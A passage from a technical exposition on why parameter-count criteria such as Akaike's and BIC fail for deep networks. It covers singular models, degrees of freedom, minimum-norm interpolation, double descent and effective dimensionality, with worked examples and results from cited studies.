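The derivation keeps $p$ fixed and lets $n$ grow. Linear regression shows what happens when the two are closer together. With normally distributed inputs and noise of known variance, the exact expected gap is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{p}{n} + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

For 100 examples and 5 parameters, the expression gives 0.052 nats, very close to Akaike's 0.05. For 90 parameters it gives 5.45, about six times Akaike's 0.90. The training loss still falls as the formula predicts, but the loss on fresh data rises much faster. The expression no longer applies once $p$ reaches $n$, and after that the test error can fall again.

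The Inception network has 33 parameters per training image, so even step 5 is impossible with matrices estimated from those images. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in only nine independent ways, so each image contributes at most nine directions to the estimated Fisher information. The 50,000 images therefore cover at most 450,000 of the 1,649,402 directions in weight space. The estimate is zero in the other 1.2 million or so, which means the matrix has no inverse.

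Chen, Bu and Wornell (2023), in *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime*, replace the count with a quantity that also makes sense for large $p$. They consider a training method that draws the weights at random, favouring those with low training loss. An exact formula from earlier work equates this method's expected gap with a measure of how strongly the weights depend on the training set. Chen and colleagues prove that this measure becomes $p/n$ when $p$ is fixed and $n$ grows. The parameter count is thus a special case, and there is no reason to expect it to apply to deep networks.

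### Surplus hidden units

Akaike's derivation also needs a single best weight vector $w^*$. Neural networks often have infinitely many. Suppose that the true rule is $3\tanh(x)$ and the network computes

$$b_1 \tanh(a_1 x) + b_2 \tanh(a_2 x)$$

One solution sets $a_1 = 1$, $b_1 = 3$ and $b_2 = 0$. The second hidden unit then has no effect on the output, so its input weight $a_2$ can take any value. Another solution sets $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and splits the 3 between $b_1$ and $b_2$ in any proportion. The loss is flat and the Fisher information is zero along each of these lines of solutions, so the model is singular. In ReLU networks this happens even without surplus units, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and offset and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged.

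Katsuyuki Hagiwara and two co-authors raised this objection to Akaike's criterion in 1993. Murata and colleagues acknowledged that the trace could not be calculated in such cases, but they expected its limit as the weights approached those cases to remain valid.

Later results for fully fitted networks went against that hope. In *Upper bound of the expected training error of neural network regression*, Hagiwara, Hayasaka and colleagues (2001) studied networks fitted to pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The network information criterion assumes that $p$ parameters lower the expected training error by $p\sigma^2/n$. They proved that each hidden unit with a bell-shaped response lowers it by at least $2\sigma^2 \ln n / n$. With 1,000 examples, $2 \ln n$ is about 14, so one hidden unit fits at least as much noise as about 14 parameters of a regular model.

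The reason is that training can fit surplus units to noise. Fukumizu, in *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*, analysed networks with one input and tanh units. Two surplus units with opposite signs can form a bump over any interval of the input. If we divide the input range into $m$ intervals and compute a standardised score for the noise in each, training can place the bump where the score is most extreme. The largest of $m$ independent scores is about $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$, and the log-likelihood rises by half its square, or $\ln m$. More data allow more intervals, and Fukumizu proved that the gain can grow at least in proportion to $\ln n$. In a regular model, the two units' six parameters would raise the log-likelihood by an average of 3 nats, however large $n$ became.

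Fitting more noise also makes the predictions worse. Hagiwara (2002), in *On the Problem in Model Selection of Neural Network Regression*, proved that such networks have a higher expected test error than regular models, at least when the test inputs are the same as the training inputs. So Akaike's penalty is too low for a small, fully fitted network with surplus units, although it is far too high for the Inception network.

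### No finite optimum, and training that stops early

If a network can classify every training example correctly, no set of weights minimizes its log loss on the training data. Take two classes and an example with a margin of 3, for which the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-3}) = 0.049$ nats. Doubling the last layer's weights and offsets doubles the margin and cuts the loss to 0.0025. Further doublings bring the loss closer to zero, but it never reaches zero. The weights $\hat w$ in the derivation therefore do not exist, and there is no minimum around which to make a quadratic approximation.

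Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, ran into this problem with a tiny network for the exclusive-or function, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The data contained no noise, so the weights could grow without limit. Gao and Jojic prevented this by changing the target from 1 to 0.9. Weight decay also restores a finite minimum. But the Inception network fitted both true and random labels perfectly without weight decay, so it had no finite optimum in either case.

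In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, which can make a large difference when a network has surplus units. In *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* (1998), Fukumizu trained a network with two hidden units on 100 noisy observations of a function that is zero everywhere. The network's error reached a minimum partway through training and then rose. When the true function needed both hidden units, the error did not rise meaningfully. For linear networks, Fukumizu showed that stopping early helps because the part of the fitted function that comes only from noise is still smaller partway through training than in the final solution.

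The same network can overfit more or less depending on when training ends, but Akaike's penalty does not change. Stopping training early is one way a large network can avoid the heavy overfitting predicted by the results for fully fitted networks.

### True and random labels

Akaike's criterion fails the random-label test. The penalty is 1,649,402 nats in both Inception runs. Both runs reached 100% training accuracy, so the correct class always ranked first among the ten and had a probability of at least 10%. Each run's total training loss was therefore between 0 and 115,129 nats, and the two scores can differ by at most 7% of the penalty. The actual difference should be much smaller, since long training pushes both losses towards zero.

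The criterion can even give a network that memorises random labels a better score than guessing. Zhang's group proved that a two-layer network with only 102,352 weights can fit any labelling of the training images. If a fixed rule turns the network's output into probabilities sharply concentrated on the nearest class number, its training loss is practically zero and its score is about 102,352 nats, which is better than the 115,129 for guessing.

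Takeuchi's penalty is more likely than Akaike's to track the gap between training and test log loss, because its covariance $C$ depends on the actual labels. In *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) trained a network with one hidden layer on 2,000 photographs of house numbers and randomised a growing share of the labels. Takeuchi's penalty followed the gap more closely than Akaike's did. It also predicted the gap well across five small architectures, three datasets and various training settings, while the curvature $H$ alone did much worse.

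The group had to ignore directions in which the loss was nearly flat, because dividing by their curvature would have made the penalty extremely large. More importantly, it calculated both matrices on test images. When a network fits every training label with high confidence, the gradients and curvature on the training images are both close to zero, so they provide little information for estimating the penalty. The experiment therefore supports the formula as a description of the gap, but anyone with labelled test images can measure the gap directly.

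For larger networks, the matrices are also too big to compute. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) report in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* that the exact calculation for ResNet-8, a small image network, would need more than 200 terabytes of memory. They kept only the diagonal entries, or used an even simpler ratio of traces, and estimated the penalty from validation data. Across more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures, the estimates correlated well with the gap when the networks were close to the neural tangent kernel regime. Networks in this regime are so wide that their weights barely move during training, and they behave almost like linear models in those weights.

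The correlation disappeared outside the regime, and for one small three-layer network it was negative even with the exact calculation. The group judged closeness to the regime mainly by the ratio $p/n$, which it calls only a rough guide. Its theoretical argument also assumes that the training loss has a single minimiser. Even a linear model has many minimisers when $p$ exceeds $n$, so the assumption can hold only if the starting weights determine which minimiser training reaches.

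Thomas's group proposed the ratio of traces $\text{tr}(C)/\text{tr}(F)$ as a shortcut and found that it overestimates small gaps. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) points out that a few large values in these matrices reflect how well the classes are separated, while the traces mostly add up the many small ones. The ratio therefore also neglects class separation almost entirely.

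### Degrees of freedom

A different repair keeps Akaike's formula but replaces $p$ with the degrees of freedom, which measure how far the predictions move when the labels change. For numerical data, with observed values $y_i$ and fitted values $\hat y_i$,

$$\text{df} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial y_i}$$

A model whose predictions closely follow each observation also follows the noise in it, which makes the training loss too optimistic.

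Suppose a line is fitted by least squares to the same five points as the polynomials, at $x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$. Raising the first observation by 1 raises the line at that point by 0.6. Doing the same to each of the other observations in turn raises the line at that observation's point by 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The five increases add up to 2, so the line has 2 degrees of freedom, the same as its number of parameters. The quartic passes through every point whatever the observations are, so each increase is 1 and it has 5 degrees of freedom. In ordinary linear regression the degrees of freedom always equal the number of parameters, $p$, but regularisation or early stopping can bring them well below $p$.

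For a classifier with $k$ classes, Gao and Jojic add up the sensitivities of $k-1$ predicted probabilities for each example, since the last probability follows from the others. To estimate the sum, they change all the label values by tiny random amounts, retrain the network from the same starting weights with the same batches, and compare the predictions. One extra training run is usually enough.

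They applied the method to networks with one to four hidden layers of sigmoid units, which have a smooth S-shaped response. On artificial data, the networks had about one degree of freedom for every 100 parameters. Wider networks had more degrees of freedom, and among networks with the same number of parameters, deeper ones had fewer. Weight decay had a strong effect across all three datasets, while the effect of dropout varied.

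Gao and Jojic then ranked the architectures by Akaike's criterion, once with each count, and compared the rankings with those from five-fold cross-validation, which trains each network five times, holding out a different fifth of the data each time. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and −1 when it is reversed.

| Data | Rank correlation using degrees of freedom | Rank correlation using the number of parameters |
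|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.99 | −0.67 |
| MNIST | 0.99 | −0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | −0.78 |

When Akaike's criterion used the parameter count, it ranked the networks in nearly reverse order, because the penalty was much larger than the training loss and the larger networks generally did better. When it used degrees of freedom instead, it chose the same network as cross-validation on all three datasets, with two training runs rather than five.

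These networks were trained with weight decay and pretrained on the inputs without labels. Gao and Jojic did not try random labels, and there is reason to expect trouble with networks that interpolate. The problem may already be visible in their exclusive-or network, which had nine parameters but always four degrees of freedom. They attribute this to symmetries that tie the weights together. A simpler explanation is that there are only four possible inputs, and a network that can match any four target values has exactly four degrees of freedom.

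On CIFAR-10, a network that reproduced any label probabilities it was given would have nine degrees of freedom per image, or 450,000 in total. The penalty would still be almost four times the loss from guessing, and it would be the same for true and random labels. The degrees of freedom can therefore differ between the two cases only if weight decay, early stopping or something similar keeps the network from reproducing every label.

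## Why more parameters can lower the error: minimum-norm solutions and double descent

Like the large networks of the 2016 experiment, linear regression with more features than training examples can fit any labels exactly, and many different weights fit them equally well. But it is simple enough that we can calculate which weights training reaches and how well they predict. Its test error can be highest when the number of parameters $p$ is close to the number of examples $n$, and can fall again as $p$ grows further.

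### Which solution gradient descent reaches

Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the $n$ training inputs, and let $y$ be the vector of labels. Weights $w$ fit the data exactly if $Xw = y$. If $p$ is larger than $n$ and no input is a combination of the others, this has infinitely many solutions. The curvature of the loss is no help in choosing between them, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it is the same at all of them. But gradient descent from zero always leads to the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the shortest weight vector:

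1. The gradient of the squared error on one example is a multiple of that example's input. Every step therefore adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights.
2. If the weights start at zero, they always remain a combination of the training inputs, $w = X^\top \alpha$.
3. An exact fit then requires $XX^\top \alpha = y$. These are $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns, with a single solution.
4. Any other exact fit has the form $w + v$ with $Xv = 0$. This makes $v$ perpendicular to every training input and so to $w$. By Pythagoras' theorem, $\|w+v\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2$, so $w$ is the shortest solution.

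If a linear model has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 2) and label 5, every point on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fits the example, including (5, 0) and (3, 1). With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75). The remaining error halves at each step, and the weights approach (1, 2), the minimum-norm solution. Its squared length is 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). For a new input of (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the training input, the minimum-norm weights predict 0 and the weights (5, 0) predict 10.

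The solution depends on the starting point. From (3, −1), the same procedure ends at (3.8, 0.6), which is the exact solution nearest to that start and has a squared length of 14.8. Neural networks start from random weights, so even for a linear model started that way, the result would hold only approximately, and only if the weights were small.

### Kernel machines and the norm

The equation $XX^\top\alpha = y$ depends on the inputs only through their inner products. A kernel machine replaces these with another measure of similarity, which amounts to linear regression on a much larger, possibly infinite, set of features. Zhang's group solved the equation directly for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST, the similarity matrix filled 30 gigabytes, and solving the equation took less than three minutes on a 24-core workstation.

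| Data | Preparation of the images | Test error without regularisation | Effect of adding regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 1.2% | No improvement |
| MNIST | Gabor wavelets, which detect local stripes and edges | 0.6% | No improvement |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 46% | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 32,000 random convolutional filters | 17% | Error falls to 15% |

All of these models fit their training labels exactly and could have fitted random ones. The 17% error on CIFAR-10 is lower than AlexNet's 24% in the same paper, and neither result used data augmentation. So deep networks are not the only models that predict well despite being able to memorise any set of labels.

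The norm of the solution depends on the labels. Suppose two similar pictures have the features (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). If both are labeled 1, the weights (1, 0) fit them, with a norm of 1. If the labels are 1 and −1, the weights have to be (0, 10), with a norm of 10. Random labels often differ between similar pictures, so fitting them usually takes larger weights than fitting the real labels. For a fixed set of features, the norm can therefore pass the random-label test.

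The norm does much worse at comparing different sets of features. On MNIST, the wavelet transform raised the norm from about 220 to 390 while halving the test error, although a larger norm should have meant worse predictions. The norm depends on scale, since doubling every feature halves the weights without changing any prediction. A new set of features can also make the task easier in ways the norm does not measure. Zhang's group concluded that the minimum norm is "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

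### Why the error peaks when p is near n

The two pictures also show what goes wrong when a model has just enough parameters to fit the data. Suppose both true labels are 0 and noise changes them to 1 and −1. The only exact fit is again (0, 10), which gives a prediction of 5 instead of 0 for a new picture with features (1, 0.5). If we add a third feature, equal to 1 for the first picture and −1 for the second, the minimum-norm weights become about (0, 0.10, 0.99). They fit the same noise, but their norm is about 1 instead of 10.

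With many features there is an exact formula. If the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then fitting the noise adds an average squared error on fresh examples of

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1} \ \text{ if } p < n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1} \ \text{ if } p > n+1$$

The first expression also explains why Akaike's criterion failed as $p$ approached $n$. The next table gives the results for 100 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, assuming that the true rule is linear in the features used. The last column shows the error that comes from having too few examples to determine all the weights.

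| Features | Error from fitting noise | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0% |
| 90 | 10 | 0% |
| 98 | 98 | 0% |
| 102 | 100 | 2% |
| 110 | 11 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

The average error from noise is infinite at 99, 100 and 101 features. Near 100 features, the training inputs hardly vary in some directions, and fitting noise along those directions requires very large weights. Extra features provide more ways to fit the same noise with small weights.

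More data can also increase the error, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows by fixing the number of features and varying the number of examples. With 1,000 features, the formula above gives an error from noise of about 1 for 500 examples and about 110 for 990.

In the table, the minimum-norm solution with 10,000 equally important features barely responds to noise, but it also misses nearly all of the signal. Good predictions require features that absorb the noise without causing the solution to miss the signal.

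### When fitting noise does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this is possible. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal components. Write $S_k = \lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots$ for the total variance in the directions that remain after the first $k$. Two quantities describe these directions:

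$$r_k = \frac{S_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{S_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}$$

Both equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have the same variance, and are smaller if a few dominate. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. If $k^*$ is small compared with $n$, the error from fitting noise is, up to constant factors,

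$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

So there must be few strong directions compared with $n$, and many more weak directions than examples. A third condition, that $r_0$ is small compared with $n$, limits the loss of signal.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, ten directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.00001. Here $k^*$ is 10 and $R_{10}$ is a million, so the expression is $\sigma^2(0.01 + 0.001)$, or about 1% of the noise variance. This is possible because the weak parts of different inputs are nearly orthogonal. The weak part of any one input has a squared length of about 10, but its inner product with another input's weak part is only around 0.01. The solution can therefore fit the noise in one training label with a multiple of that example's weak part, which hardly changes the prediction for any other input. The weak directions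 also shrink the weights on the strong ones, as weight decay would, but only by about 1%.

This kind of harmless interpolation is easiest in a space with a large but finite number of dimensions. With infinitely many dimensions and fixed variances, the conditions are very narrow. If the $k$-th variance is proportional to $k^{-a}$, no value of $a$ satisfies them. The variance has to fall like $1/k$ with an extra logarithmic factor, just fast enough for the sum of the variances to be finite.

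The theorem also assumes that the true rule is linear, apart from noise. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without this assumption, the error of the minimum-norm solution generally does not approach the lowest possible error as data accumulates.

### Double descent in experiments

Belkin and colleagues coined the term "double descent" for test error that falls, rises to a peak and falls again as models grow, but they were not the first to observe it. According to *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023), a 1989 paper by Vallet and two co-authors may have been the first to show it for minimum-norm regression.

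Belkin's group fitted 10,000 MNIST digits by linear regression on random wave-like functions of the pixels, choosing the minimum-norm solution when there were more functions than examples. At 10,000 functions, the model classified no better than chance. With more, the error fell below the lowest value reached with fewer than 10,000, and the kernel machine corresponding to infinitely many functions did best. The norm of the weights also peaked at 10,000 functions and then fell. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, raising the number of random ReLU features from 40 to 4,000 cut the scaled norm from about 695 to 159 and made the fitted curve visibly smoother.

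The group also trained both layers of networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and class, or roughly 50 hidden units. In the main runs, each network below the peak started from the trained weights of a smaller one, so that training error would fall steadily with size. The peak also appeared when every network started from random weights, but the results varied more. Counting one parameter per example and class is a poor guide for large classifiers. It implies that a network needs about a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, but the much smaller Inception V3 fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels in 2016.

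In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the pattern in modern architectures. They trained ResNet18 image networks of different widths for 4,000 epochs, and also tested five-layer convolutional networks and translation transformers. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the ResNets' test error levelled off near the point of interpolation rather than peaking. Replacing some training labels with wrong ones turned this plateau into a peak. On CIFAR-100, the error peaked even without added label noise. Data augmentation, extra label noise and more training examples make the training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks.

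Double descent can also happen over the course of training. With 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the test error of a large ResNet fell, rose and fell again as training continued. For networks only just large enough to fit the data, the error fell and then rose, so they did best with early stopping. More data sometimes raised the test loss too. For some sizes of transformer, it was higher after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than after training on 4,000.

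To cover all these cases, Nakkiran's group defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. They conjectured that raising this complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples $n$, and may raise test error when it is close to $n$. The conjecture is hard to test precisely because the group has no principled definition of "almost zero" or "well above". It also covers only whether test error rises or falls, not how large it is. For the Inception network of 2016, the effective complexity is at least 50,000 with either true or random labels, so this measure cannot explain why only the network trained on true labels predicts well.

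### Effective parameter counts

Curth's group argues that Belkin's experiments with methods other than neural networks do not contradict the classical U-curve, because the way parameters are added changes partway along the horizontal axis. The clearest case is decision trees, which predict by sorting examples into groups called leaves. Belkin's group added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more full-grown trees. Curth's group repeated the experiment but varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves gave a U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, while adding trees only lowered the error. Double descent appeared only when the two curves were joined end to end. Boosting gave similar results.

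In linear regression, the change is harder to see. Curth and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm solution with $p > n$ features equals an ordinary least-squares fit on $n$ new features built from the inputs by a form of principal component analysis. The number of fitted coefficients therefore stops growing at $n$, and further features only improve the $n$ directions being fitted. By fixing the number of components before it reached $n$, they could move the peak away from $p = n$, remove it or create several peaks. A second descent occurred even in models that never interpolated.

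To put all these methods on one scale, they measured how strongly a prediction depends on individual training labels. Each prediction is a weighted sum $\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$, and the effective number of parameters on $m$ inputs is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_j)^2$$

A method that averages the labels of the $k$ nearest neighbours gives each a weight of $1/k$, so $p_{\text{eff}} = n/k$. On the training inputs, ordinary linear regression has $p_{\text{eff}} = p$, while an interpolating linear model always has $p_{\text{eff}} = n$ because each prediction equals its own label. The degrees of freedom of an interpolating linear model are also always $n$, so neither measure can distinguish between such models on the training inputs.

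On fresh inputs, the effective parameter count can fall as features are added. In the example with 100 training examples, the count is on average 100 times the error from noise, or about 101 with 200 features, 11 with 1,000 and 1 with 10,000. When Curth's group plotted test error against this count for trees, boosting and linear regression, the curves were U-shaped, with no second descent.

This explains the peak well, but partly by construction, because in linear regression the count is the variance in different units. The count omits the missed signal. It also fails the random-label test in linear regression, because the weights $s_i(x)$ depend only on the inputs. It may be more useful for choosing between interpolating models trained on the same labels. Computing it requires fresh inputs but not their labels, and in one experiment with boosting it helped to identify good settings.

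### Effective dimensionality

A different count uses the curvature of the training loss. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived a formula that David MacKay had applied to neural networks in the early 1990s:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure the curvature of the loss in different directions, and $z$ is a positive constant. A sharply curved direction counts as almost 1 and a flat one as almost 0. With $z = 1$, eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 give a total of about 2.4. This total is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine.

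Maddox's group trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-100 and estimated each network's effective dimensionality from the 100 largest eigenvalues. Among networks with a training loss below 0.1, effective dimensionality fell as width increased, and its correlation was 0.94 with test loss and 0.92 with test error. The logarithm of the path-norm, which measures the combined size of the weights along all routes through a network, did about as well, with correlations of 0.94 with test loss and 0.98 with test error. The group prefers effective dimensionality because it is easier to interpret and was less sensitive to the experimental details.

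Curth's group objects that this measure cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not fall once $p$ exceeds $n$. But Maddox and colleagues give a linear example with 200 data points in which the measure closely follows the test error. Algebraically, the objection holds as long as $z$ and the scale of the features stay fixed. Adding a feature cannot lower the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, which are also the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian, so the sum cannot fall.

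In linear regression with squared error, the Hessian does not depend on the labels, so effective dimensionality fails the random-label test there as well. In a classifier the Hessian does depend on the labels, but Maddox's group tested only partly corrupted ones. Effective dimensionality also changes when a ReLU network's weights are rescaled without changing its function, so it is meaningful only for networks parameterised in the same way.

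### How far this applies to deep networks

The minimum-norm result holds exactly for a network when only the last layer is trained, using squared error and starting from zero. It holds approximately for very wide networks whose weights barely move. Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly even to these networks, because it requires inputs built from independent components. Ordinary deep networks also learn their features during training, and the kernel experiments show how much features matter.

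Curth's group left deep networks for future work. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) took a step in that direction by applying the same kind of count to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the networks grew past the interpolation threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising on training images but fell on test images.

Wider networks usually learn smoother functions, but *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) found signs that heavy label noise can reverse this relationship. The evidence is indirect because the paper infers smoothness from how much certain weights move during training.

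Double descent is also rare in current practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and suggests that early stopping and similar practices may be the reason. For language models, the size of the training text is probably another reason. It can far exceed the storage capacity that Morris and colleagues estimated, in which case the models never come close to interpolating it.

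In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about extending this kind of analysis. They list kernel regression among a growing number of solvable models, along with deep linear networks (which have many layers but no non-linear steps) and multi-index models (in which the label depends on only a few directions of the input). They argue that such models give useful intuition about training and lead to predictions that researchers can test on real networks. But they also call the present understanding of neural networks "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in everyday practice. For a network like Inception, the minimum-norm account is still an analogy, and nobody knows which norm training would have to keep small.

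## The marginal likelihood and the Bayesian information criterion

The minimum-norm account follows one solution among the many that fit the training data. Bayesian model comparison instead averages over all possible weights, including those that fit badly. It starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights that the analyst chooses before looking at the labels. The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the likelihood of the training data $D$ averaged over this prior:

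$$p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

If two models were equally plausible beforehand, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods gives the odds between them once the data are in.

### A penalty that does not count parameters

Suppose a coin gives six heads in ten tosses. A model with no parameters assumes a fair coin and gives that particular sequence a probability of 0.00098. A second model has one parameter, the chance of heads, with a uniform prior. Its best setting, 0.6, gives the sequence a probability of 0.00119, but the average over all settings is only 0.00043 because most of them fit badly. The marginal likelihood is therefore about 2.3 times higher for the fair coin. With nine heads instead of six, it is about 9 times higher for the second model.

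Nothing in this calculation counts parameters. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, makes the penalty explicit:

$$\ln p(D) = \text{average of } \ln p(D \mid w) \text{ over the posterior} \;-\; \text{KL}(\text{posterior} \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

The posterior is the prior reweighted by how well each setting of the weights fits the data, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If the data provide no information about a weight, that weight keeps its prior distribution and adds nothing to the penalty.

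The same formula shows how strongly the comparison depends on the prior. Take a single measurement with a noise variance of 1, and compare a model in which the true value is exactly 0 with one in which it comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. If the measurement is 3, the first model gives it a density of 0.0044. The second gives 0.038 for $s = 10$ but only 0.0004 for $s = 1{,}000$, so the preferred model changes even though the second has one parameter in both cases. For any fixed measurement, the first model is preferred once $s$ is large enough, a result known as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

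### Laplace's method

For most models the integral has no exact solution. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, approximates it with Laplace's method, which replaces the likelihood with a bell-shaped peak around the best-fitting weights $\hat w$:

1. The likelihood is $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the average training loss. Near its minimum, the total loss is about $nL_n(\hat w) + \frac{n}{2}(w-\hat w)^\top H (w-\hat w)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives.
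2. The likelihood is therefore a peak whose width in every direction shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. For large $n$ the prior hardly varies across the peak, so the constant $\varphi(\hat w)$ can replace it.
3. The volume under such a peak in $p$ dimensions is its height times $(2\pi/n)^{p/2}/\sqrt{\det H}$.
4. Taking minus the logarithm gives

$$-\ln p(D) \approx nL_n(\hat w) + \frac{p}{2}\ln n - \frac{p}{2}\ln 2\pi + \frac12 \ln\det H - \ln\varphi(\hat w)$$

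Only the first two terms grow with $n$, and the criterion keeps just those:

$$\text{BIC} = nL_n(\hat w) + \frac{p}{2}\ln n$$

Statistical software usually reports twice this number. For the coin with six heads in ten tosses, the formula gives 7.9 nats, close to the exact 7.7.

The prior has dropped out of the formula, which makes BIC easy to use, but Mattei points out that the criterion still implicitly assumes a particular prior, which carries about as much information as one extra observation. BIC also has a different aim from Akaike's criterion, which estimates the loss on fresh data. If the true model is among the candidates and the usual conditions hold, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

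On CIFAR-10, the BIC penalty is $\frac12 \ln 50{,}000 = 5.41$ nats per parameter. Uniform guessing has a loss of 115,129 nats, so it has a better BIC than any network with more than about 21,300 parameters, however well the network fits. To stay within that limit, an MLP with one hidden layer can have at most nine hidden units. The penalty for the small Inception network is 8.9 million nats, about 78 times the loss from guessing.

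Like Akaike's criterion, BIC fails the random-label test because it gives a network that memorises its training labels the same score whether those labels are real or random. Its heavier penalty does avoid one mistake of Akaike's criterion, which ranks memorising random labels above guessing. Under BIC, the two-layer network with 102,352 weights that can memorise any labelling scores about 554,000 nats, which is much worse than guessing, even when the labels are real.

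### Recovering a small network

BIC can work very well for networks with far fewer weights than examples. McInerney and Burke (2024), in *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection*, generated data from a network with three inputs, three hidden units and 16 weights, then added ten irrelevant inputs. They tested whether a search procedure could find the right inputs and the right number of hidden units, up to ten. The procedure removed hidden units first, then inputs, and finally tried small changes to both. Each candidate network was fitted from five random starting points without weight decay. They ran the search on 1,000 simulated data sets of each size, comparing candidates by BIC, Akaike's criterion or squared error on a separate validation set.

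| Examples | Score used to choose | Exactly the right architecture | Median number of weights | Median squared error on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | BIC | 43% | 16 | 0.86 |
| 250 | Validation error | 1% | 27 | 1.30 |
| 250 | Akaike's criterion | 0% | 144 | 2.29 |
| 500 | BIC | 85% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 500 | Validation error | 0% | 37 | 0.57 |
| 500 | Akaike's criterion | 0% | 144 | 1.03 |
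| 1,000 | BIC | 99% | 16 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | Validation error | 0% | 34 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | Akaike's criterion | 0% | 141 | 0.76 |

Akaike's criterion nearly always chose a network close to the largest available, which has 151 weights, probably because surplus hidden units can fit noise. With 1,000 examples, the lower bound from Hagiwara's group on how much one bell-shaped unit improves the fit this way is 6.9 nats. A hidden unit in a network with three inputs has five weights, so Akaike's criterion penalizes it by 5 nats and BIC by 17. This comparison is only a rough guide because McInerney and Burke used units of a different shape.

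BIC's success here does not show that it approximates the evidence accurately. It may penalize a surplus unit too heavily, but that does no harm when the true network is small and the aim is to find it. Another simulation generated the data from a formula with squares and products instead of a network. BIC identified the five relevant inputs in 2%, 50% and 93% of those runs at the three sample sizes.

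### Flat directions and the learning coefficient

Laplace's method requires a peak that narrows in every direction as data accumulate. In a singular model, moving the parameters in some directions does not change the function, as with the input weight of an unused hidden unit. The likelihood stays constant along these directions however much data there is, so the determinant of $H$ is zero and the formula in step 4 no longer applies. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, therefore reject the argument that deep networks must have low evidence because BIC gives them poor scores. BIC's penalty includes $\frac12\ln n$ for every weight, even those that the data do not determine.

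A better approximation starts from volume. With $n$ examples, the data can barely distinguish the best weights $w^*$ from any others whose expected loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum. The evidence is then roughly the likelihood at $w^*$ times the share of the prior that lies within this margin. Let $V(t)$ be the share of the prior with an excess loss below $t$. For small $t$, and under fairly general conditions,

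$$V(t) \approx c\; t^{\lambda} \left(\ln \tfrac1t\right)^{m-1}$$

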